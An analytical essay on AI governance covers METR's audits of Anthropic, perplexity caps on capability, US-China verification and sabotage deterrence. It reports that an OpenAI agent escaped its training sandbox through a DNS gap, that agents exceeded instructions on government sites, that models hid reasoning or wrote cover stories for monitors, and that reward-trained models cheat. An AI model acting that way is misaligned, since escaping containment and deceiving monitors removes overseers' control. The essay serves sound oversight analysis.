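On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" and used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have removed passages or vetoed publication, but it did neither. METR made minor wording changes after hearing from the company and kept all its conclusions.

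The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. A model that is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm may still be misaligned, and its safeguards may not work. On this view, the risk would rise as models became more capable, unless the safeguards or the training improved too.

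They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples, left out of the public one, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Doubts about detection greatly affect how much a "low risk" result should reassure a reader. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the assessment method reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If the method also reports "low" 70% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" result reduces the reader's estimate only to about 16%. If it reports "low" just 10% of the time when the risk is high, the same result reduces the estimate to less than 3%.

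In May, METR had reached a similar verdict about automated research when it assessed Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Other evidence persuaded METR, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any field of research. So a company can be right about its model without having shown it, and a decision-maker who reads only the conclusion won't know whether the company's evidence supports it.

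### What an auditor would need

Reviewers need to see more than a company's written account. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had an unredacted draft, written answers to questions and interviews with staff, more than it had for the October 2026 review. In September, METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days for a preliminary look at its research abilities, and relied largely on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

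Access has since improved. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Level Access* (Akinai, 2026), a Japanese article, reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, desks and almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it has no veto over their published risk analysis. But the company can still remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate reason, and publishing such details could even make AI more dangerous, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgment.

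Some people think METR hasn't earned that trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close would often have to withdraw from an audit. In METR's favour, it did the September work unpaid and has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic. Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic's arrangement with METR is voluntary, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

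Even an independent auditor with full access would need a standard to judge by. METR has pointed to AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' independence, access and transparency, but it doesn't define how safe a model has to be. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She wants investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that outside scientists can check their reasoning and tell good evaluators from lenient ones.

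The auditors whom frontier developers must hire by the end of December will therefore have no agreed rule for when to fail a model. A first version of such a rule could count any of these as a failure:

- Auditors feed the monitors known examples of bad conduct, and the monitors miss more than an agreed share.
- The model behaves noticeably worse when testers remove the signs of a test.
- Something happens that the safety case called very unlikely.
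- The developer withholds evidence on which one of its main claims depends.

None of these requires a complete theory of alignment, and auditors could start using them now. Auditors who used them would sometimes fail a safe model. Such mistakes are easier to accept if failing leads to a delay and more testing than if it leads to a permanent ban.

### From evidence to a decision

A failed test matters only if somebody acts on it. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI slowed its development work in August after the Hugging Face break-in and also delayed a model release for a safety review. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that in September the company released GPT-6 Astra in stages, first to a limited set of organisations, even though the model's hacking ability met OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold. A company can reasonably respond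 to a crossed threshold by strengthening safeguards instead of halting. But people outside the company then have to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough, and so they again face all the difficulties of testing them.

Anthropic has also given itself more freedom. Calvin criticizes the new version of the company's safety policy for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when the science is unsettled, but a weak safety case no longer commits the company to slow down or stop.

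Some of the people closest to the evidence are alarmed by it. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said the newest models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the monitors. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

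OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It added that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

The employees' accounts are anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can check them against test results. The accounts still deserve some weight because the employees have seen models that METR's October reviewers had not assessed. If the employees are right, those models may already be too capable for the argument that persuaded METR in October. The companies could help settle this by sharing failed containment tests, as well as successful ones, with outside evaluators.

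## Could developers agree on limits to capability?

A company that holds back a dangerous model on its own falls behind rivals that don't. OpenAI's leaders therefore want the leading developers to accept the same limits. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models, and set shared safety standards, by how well the models predict text. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman backed this measure, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

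The agreement would proceed in rounds. Developers would agree on a score that none of their models may beat. They would then work on understanding and monitoring their existing models, and raise the limit only after reaching an agreed milestone in that work.

Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so the limits could loosen as safety methods improved or people's own abilities grew. They tie the first threshold to monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing and why from its outputs and recorded reasoning. This is already a problem, since GPT-6.2 Astra got better at evading monitors in some of OpenAI's tests.

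Altman and Brockman give no figure for the first limit and no date for setting it. As Constantin points out, they also don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The companies that signed the White House accord had agreed to work out standards together, and Altman suggested that perplexity could be part of that discussion.

### OpenAI's pause in September

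Altman and Brockman can point to a recent case in which their own company paused training of its frontier models. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search for information inside a closed training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. It used the gap to reach a public chatbot outside. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report of OpenAI's account.

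OpenAI paused the training, evaluation and internal use with tools of its newest models. ChatGPT and its other public services kept running. The company abandoned the affected training run, even though its reward system already penalised such escapes, and planned a new run with more safeguards against them.

OpenAI announced the pause in training on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Training restarted on 1 October after 11 days (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026), which implies that it stopped on the day of the escape.

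This was OpenAI's second halt in three months. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had also moved resources from frontier training to safety after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic suspended some non-essential training too, and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

So developers will sometimes stop without an agreement, at least for a few days after something goes wrong. Altman and Brockman say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough for it to restart. Under a shared limit, a company would have to stop before an incident, for longer, and on terms it couldn't change by itself.

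### Loss and perplexity

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Later training, much of it reinforcement learning, rewards the model for results such as solving a problem or finishing a task.

Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts after the first stage. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If that was 50%, the loss on the word is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If it was 10%, the loss is 2.30. The tester does this for every token in a text that the model hasn't seen and averages the results:

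loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = *e*^loss

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. Loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better for both.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own computer code. GPT-4o's loss was about 0.904 and GPT-4.5's about 0.876, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news item. GPT-4o therefore gave the correct token a typical probability (the geometric mean) of *e*^−0.904 = 40.5%, and GPT-4.5 gave it *e*^−0.876 = 41.6%. Small differences on this scale can matter.

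### The appeal of a pretraining measure

Loss is an average over a very large number of predictions, so it tends to improve gradually as a developer adds data and compute, whereas a test of whether a model can complete a task may show no progress for years and then jump. Developers can also forecast a large model's loss from much smaller training runs, so a company could tell in advance whether a planned run would break the limit.

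A developer knows the loss as soon as pretraining ends, before employees or customers use the finished model. A limit on loss could therefore cover internal deployment, which an inspection just before release would miss. Testers also calculate the loss directly from the model's probabilities, so the model has less opportunity to recognise a test and behave well because of it.

Loss also registers the gains from more efficient training methods, which the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the Sanders bill miss.

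OpenAI's figures suggest that this matters now. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 took about 15 months at the old rate and takes about two at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code was small.

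It is much less clear where to put the limit. Even small language models predict the next word better than people do, so human performance is not a natural place to set a limit that is meant to be relative to people. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki acknowledges that loss is only weakly linked to results on practical tests and that nobody knows how low it can go. Some text is unpredictable for any reader, so loss will level off above zero, and near that level a tiny improvement might come with a large gain in ability.

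### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss "an excellent research tool" and says he is eager to work on shared measures, but he thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most important is that loss ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan compares models that have similar losses but different scores on AECI, an index that combines many tests into one number:

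| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

A limit of 0.90 on loss would have allowed o3 and blocked GPT-4.5, although o3 scored 12 points higher. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, and the gains from that don't appear in the loss. The loss of OpenAI's models also barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while their abilities improved greatly.

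AECI seems to be Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI. Anthropic added many private tests to its version, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones, according to the web page *Epoch AI*. The table is still strong evidence for Kaplan's point, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also found that progress sped up at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

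The second drawback Kaplan gives is that a company can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. The third is that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A model trained with rewards can learn to cheat to get them, or to hide its cheating from whoever gives them out. A badly designed limit might therefore make models harder to monitor, even though OpenAI wants the limit to keep them monitorable.

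The companies' figures also can't be compared directly, since each company measures loss on its own private code. oaoage reports that only the slopes of the curves are comparable. Even on the same text, companies that split it into tokens differently would get different scores. Suppose one model gives a word a 25% probability as a single token, for a perplexity of 4. Another model splits the word in two and gives each half 50%, for a perplexity of 2, although it predicts the whole word equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens corrects for this difference in tokens.

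### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

If loss stayed fixed, models would keep improving through later training. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It fits an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's public index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models of that period improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

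If the same applied to closed models, a limit on loss would make one year's progress take about two years, with an interval of 16 months to nearly three years.

Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to closed models. He also says a limit could at most halve the speed, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more people and compute into everything else. But the slowdown may be larger than that, because some open-weight developers train on the outputs of closed models and would gain less from them if closed models improved more slowly. Ivanov does answer one of Ord's criticisms, that newer models might look better on OpenAI's measure because their developers had trained them on more code. Among the open-weight models, measuring loss on code instead of ordinary web text made little difference.

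Progress at half speed could still be too fast. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably design smarter successors without breaking the limit. They still support OpenAI's proposal as a first standard that developers could extend.

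### Kaplan's other measures

Kaplan would track overall capability, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He mainly wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and these measures are more directly related to that danger than loss is. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute.

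| Measure | What it could catch | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining loss | A stronger base model, before anyone uses it | Misses later training |
| Overall capability | Gains from any stage of training | Models outgrow the tests |
| Evading monitors | Loss of monitorability | A model may hide the ability |
| Speed-up of research | Approaching recursive self-improvement | Experts read the same evidence differently |
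| Compute spent on capabilities | Effort, before it produces results | Companies can relabel their work |

Kaplan's measures are more relevant than loss but harder to turn into a rule. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October, it had unusually good access, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Two companies with a commercial interest in the answer would have even more trouble agreeing on whether one of them had exceeded a limit.

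Limiting the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities avoids some of this, but it requires a definition of "improving capabilities". Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the definition hardest to evade would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one that exempts some safety and product work, so that companies could put the compute freed from capabilities work to good use. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities work.

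Combining these measures looks better than relying on any one of them. Loss could give early warning of a stronger base model, and whether the company may use the finished model could then depend on tests of it. Participants in the expert survey and public consultation behind *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) favoured a similar approach, with different metrics for different decisions. They also generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set the thresholds alone.

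### Who would check the figures

Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared set of test text. The body would then have to detect cheating, because companies usually want their models to look good, but under a limit they would want them to look worse than they are. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing Z is infinite, however capable the model is.

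A company could do the same thing less obviously. If its model gave one token in every thousand a probability ten trillion times too low, the loss would rise by about 0.03, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. An auditor who looked at the scores for individual tokens would notice. Other cases are harder to judge, such as when a company switches to predicting several tokens at once and says it has good technical reasons. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to try retraining a model to bring out abilities that its developer has hidden.

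The auditors would also need to know that they had seen every model. A company could submit one that met the limit and train another in secret, so the auditors would have to account for its compute. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the kind of access that METR's staff received in October, and to have them monitor its measurements and report incidents. If the other developers did the same, they would have most of what an agreement needs, but they would still lack someone with the authority to rule that a company had broken it.

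### Whether a company gains by cheating

If a company secretly kept developing AI for six months while its rivals stopped, its models' loss would fall by about 0.08 at the pace OpenAI has recorded this year. That would be a large lead, nearly three times the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

The temptation to break the limit would grow over time, because researchers would keep finding better training methods even if they couldn't use them on a frontier model. A company that broke the limit could apply all of those methods at once, and a thief or a careless employee could pass them to someone outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into pretraining methods as well as the training runs. Companies that had kept to the limit could also use the unused methods to catch up. A cheater's lead would last only until the others found out and trained new models,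 so fast detection would make cheating much less attractive.

Whether an agreement lasts also depends on what the companies want. If each wants above all to be first, each does best by cheating, whatever the others do, and the agreement will probably collapse without a penalty. But Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier developer should make the same commitment. A company that means this would stop if it could be sure the others had stopped, so good auditing might be enough to hold the agreement together. Outsiders can't tell which kind of company they are dealing with, and a new chief executive or a shortage of money could change a company's priorities. Developers that never joined, including those in China, would be free to carry on unless their governments also agreed to limits.

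### Would competition law allow it?

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals agreeing to hold back their products. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI not to train better models would look similar at first, but it would be meant to protect people, whereas the carmakers' deal left the public with dirtier air.

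American antitrust law could also make such an agreement difficult. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private companies can sue for three times their losses. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, because the court would not accept that competition itself was too dangerous. But companies in many industries legally write joint safety standards, and judges usually weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. A narrow, temporary limit set with help from outside experts would have a better chance in court than a private deal among five chief executives.

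The government could remove much of the doubt. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, or go beyond the emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act and set the limits itself. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain government-sponsored voluntary agreements for national defence, and a president might try to bring a limit on AI under that provision. Trump seems unlikely to try. The day after OpenAI announced its September pause, Condon reported him saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

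Without official help, the safest course is for each company to announce its own limit and keep to it independently. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as something developers could adopt individually. The law generally allows a company to copy a rival's public policy if the two haven't agreed to act together. But any company could drop its limit whenever it liked, and the others would have no agreement to enforce.

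## Could rival states hold each other to limits?

The US government could order every American developer to slow down, but it has no such power over Chinese ones. Critics of restraint argue that a country that slows down alone hands its rival the lead, along with whatever military and economic power the most capable AI brings. During a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States stay ahead of China, and said the American lead was the reason China wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If he is right, staying ahead gives Washington something to bargain with. But a country that is behind may decide to catch up before it agrees to anything.

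### When racing pays

The race argument depends on what leaders think the winner would get. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to restrain their developers or race to build a superintelligence, and neither sees the other's choice in time to react. If both restrain their developers, each gets a payoff of 6. If one country wins the race and keeps control of the superintelligence, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If the winner loses control, both get −20. When both race, each has an even chance of winning.

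These numbers are invented, but they show how the choice changes with leaders' beliefs. Here are the results if both governments are certain that the winner would stay in control, with the US result first in each cell:

| | China restrains | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US restrains** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **US races** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing whether or not China races, and the same is true of China. So both race and each gets a payoff of 5, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. Promises don't help, because each side gains by breaking them.

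Now suppose both governments think the winner has only a 50% chance of staying in control. Racing alone is then worth half of 10 plus half of −20, which is −5.

| | China restrains | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US restrains** | 6, 6 | −10, −5 |
| **US races** | −5, −10 | −7.5, −7.5 |

Neither country now has a reason to break an agreement that it expects the other to keep. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, because both sides prefer mutual restraint and each only needs to be confident that the other will hold back. But a government that expects its rival to race does slightly better by racing too, since the disaster is just as likely either way and racing gives it a chance to win. Two governments could therefore end up in a race that neither wants.

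As control looks more likely, a government needs to be much surer that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. At a 50% chance of control, it should hold back if it sees at least a 19% chance that its rival will do the same. At an 80% chance of control, it needs to be at least 67% sure. Above about 87%, it should not hold back even if it is certain its rival will, so the situation is a prisoner's dilemma again.

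Evidence that developers can't control their models could help diplomacy, since governments might be more tempted to race if they saw evidence of control. But both governments have to be worried about losing control. If American leaders were sure of staying in control and Chinese leaders were not, the Americans would race, and the Chinese, expecting this, would race too.

### What the two governments say

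Public statements give only a rough idea of what Trump and Xi believe. They met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time in 2026, and expected to meet again at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). According to the Chinese government's account, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xinhua, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*).

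Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that the technology was "almost completely good" but had bad elements that needed careful management. He opposed regulation that would stifle it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi called AI an engine of growth and urged countries to use more of it. Neither leader said how likely he thought a loss of control was, so it is hard to tell which of the two tables is closer to each leader's view.

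In September the US and Chinese governments set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue where they can discuss this, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Kratsios warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". On 10 November Bessent said it would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep people in charge of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

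Even a basic communication channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes a test and gets into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might well assume the US government had ordered it. A quick warning would give them another explanation, though they would need some reason to believe it.

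Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). This understanding goes further than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But approving a target list in a few seconds could count as human involvement, and the understanding with Trump doesn't limit what either country builds.

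### The gap and the chips

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The best Chinese models were still some months behind in December. Unreleased American models may make the true gap wider. A seven-month lead would let the United States pause for a few months without falling behind, but not for the years a ban might last.

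The United States tries to widen the gap mainly by controlling chips. Chinese developers had been legally avoiding the export rules by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November, the day Trump met Xi, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

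Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot wants the rule relaxed, so people close to it have a reason to stress the damage. If the estimate is right, the rule would slow Moonshot considerably but not stop it.

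Smuggling weakens the controls by an unknown amount. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

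The controls also affect the chance of an agreement. Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators say more controls will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If the firms succeed, Washington will lose both its hold over China's chip supply and its best means of counting Chinese chips. Washington could instead offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but American negotiators kept chip controls out of the September talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

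### Checking compliance

Better monitoring could make an agreement hold even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the first table, a country that raced alone gained 10 because its rival found out too late. If the rival found out in time to join the race, the first country would get only 5. Cheating therefore yields less on average than the 6 from mutual restraint whenever the chance of early detection is above 80%.

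Inspectors have something physical to look for because large training runs need so many chips. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would take 100,000 of them about a month and draw around 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. A run of 10^24 operations, the cap in MIRI's proposed treaty, would take 1,000 of them about a month and draw only about 1.4 megawatts. An ordinary industrial building could hold that many chips, and its electricity use would not stand out.

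| Method | What it can reveal | How a state might evade it | What is ready |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting chips | How much computing power a country has | Smuggling chips or secretly making them | Makers have sales records, but there is no international registry |
| Inspecting data centres | Whether the declared chips are there and what they are doing | Hiding a site or faking its records | Inspectors could count chips now; tools to check the work are unproven |
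| Monitoring power and heat | Large sites that nobody declared | Using many small sites or claiming that a site does other work | Satellites and electricity meters already do this for large sites |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Frightening staff or telling very few of them | Governments could offer rewards and asylum now |

A registry would also have to deal with chips that are already missing. If all 140,000 chips in the smuggling estimate were as powerful as an H100 and were in one place, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks.

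Knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are being used for. The same data centre could be training a forbidden model or running a permitted one for customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers.

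One monitoring device could tap the network cables to record what goes in and out of a group of chips. The country being inspected would declare what calculation the chips performed. Inspectors would rerun a random part of it in a secure room and compare the results, so they would never need to take a copy of the model home. Sensors that measure power draw would help show whether the chips also did undeclared work.

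Several layers together could reach the 80% chance of detection needed in the example, even if no single layer could. If each had a 40% chance of catching a cheat and worked independently, three would catch it 78% of the time and all six 95% of the time. But the government being inspected controls the buildings, the power supply and the staff, so several layers could fail together, as they could in a developer's safety case.

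Baker and colleagues say that some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against serious attempts to defeat it, and that states will need substantial research progress before they can be confident in the results. Even rerunning a calculation is awkward, because the same model can give slightly different numbers on different equipment, and inspectors have to tell harmless differences from signs of cheating. The devices must also be secure enough that the host can't tamper with them and the inspecting country can't use them for spying.

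The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but they would work unevenly. An American engineer could report a secret training run to a journalist or a member of Congress. A Chinese engineer, or an American on a classified project, would take a much greater risk by doing so. Verification would also miss more efficient training methods, which can make a model more dangerous without exceeding a compute limit.

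### The nuclear comparison

Governments have partly solved a similar problem with nuclear weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they don't divert uranium or plutonium to bombs.

Belfield's 2024 paper, which also proposed the allied partnership, applies both ideas to AI. An International AI Agency would set safeguards, monitor national regulators and help share the benefits of the technology. A Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier models. Belfield would build the chip agreement in stages:

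1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identity and an entry in a registry.
2. Owners record each transfer, and auditors check chips at random.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips themselves.
4. The agreement backs up the agency's inspections, and countries that refuse them lose access to chips.

Auditors could check some chips remotely without learning what the chips were computing. They would send a cryptographic puzzle to a randomly chosen chip, and a late answer would suggest that the chip was busy with an unreported run.

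In one way, chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. But he admits that his plan would make much less sense if developers needed less compute or could spread training over many small sites.

The nuclear record is mixed. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Still, fewer than a dozen countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas in the early 1960s President John F. Kennedy feared there could be 15 to 25 within about a decade.

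The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor guide to limiting the two leading AI powers. It let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, while other countries agreed not to acquire them. Under a similar chip agreement, China would have to accept inspections to buy from an industry that the United States can largely stop from selling to it. China might agree if it badly needed the chips, but the offer becomes less attractive as it makes more of its own.

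Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent. The two governments limited their missiles in 1972, in the middle of the Cold War. They didn't have to trust each other, because they could check compliance by counting missile silos from satellites. They accepted inspections of each other's missile sites only in 1987. AI systems, unlike silos, can improve through a change in software, so early AI limits would probably likewise have to cover things that each side can see without much help, such as very large data centres.

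### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think states could restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) say they expect a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. It might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and as a last resort it could bomb the rival's data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to make such a bid. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

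Deterrence by threat of sabotage doesn't require the two sides to agree on anything, which suits governments that distrust each other. The threat is also fairly credible, because data centres are large and fragile and depend on power lines and cooling. In the payoff tables, sabotage would take away much of what a country gains by racing alone.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states would struggle to tell how close a rival was and to stop it reliably. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's treaty proposal, wanted a clearer line that no state may cross. A bid for dominance could look like a normal training run until very late, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. A government might therefore act too late if it waited for proof, or start a war over a commercial product if it acted on suspicion.

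Sabotage might also only delay a project. If the attackers missed a copy of the weights, the developer could carry on at another site, probably in greater secrecy. MAIM requires the side that feels threatened to strike first, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, so leaders can wait to see whether an attack comes.

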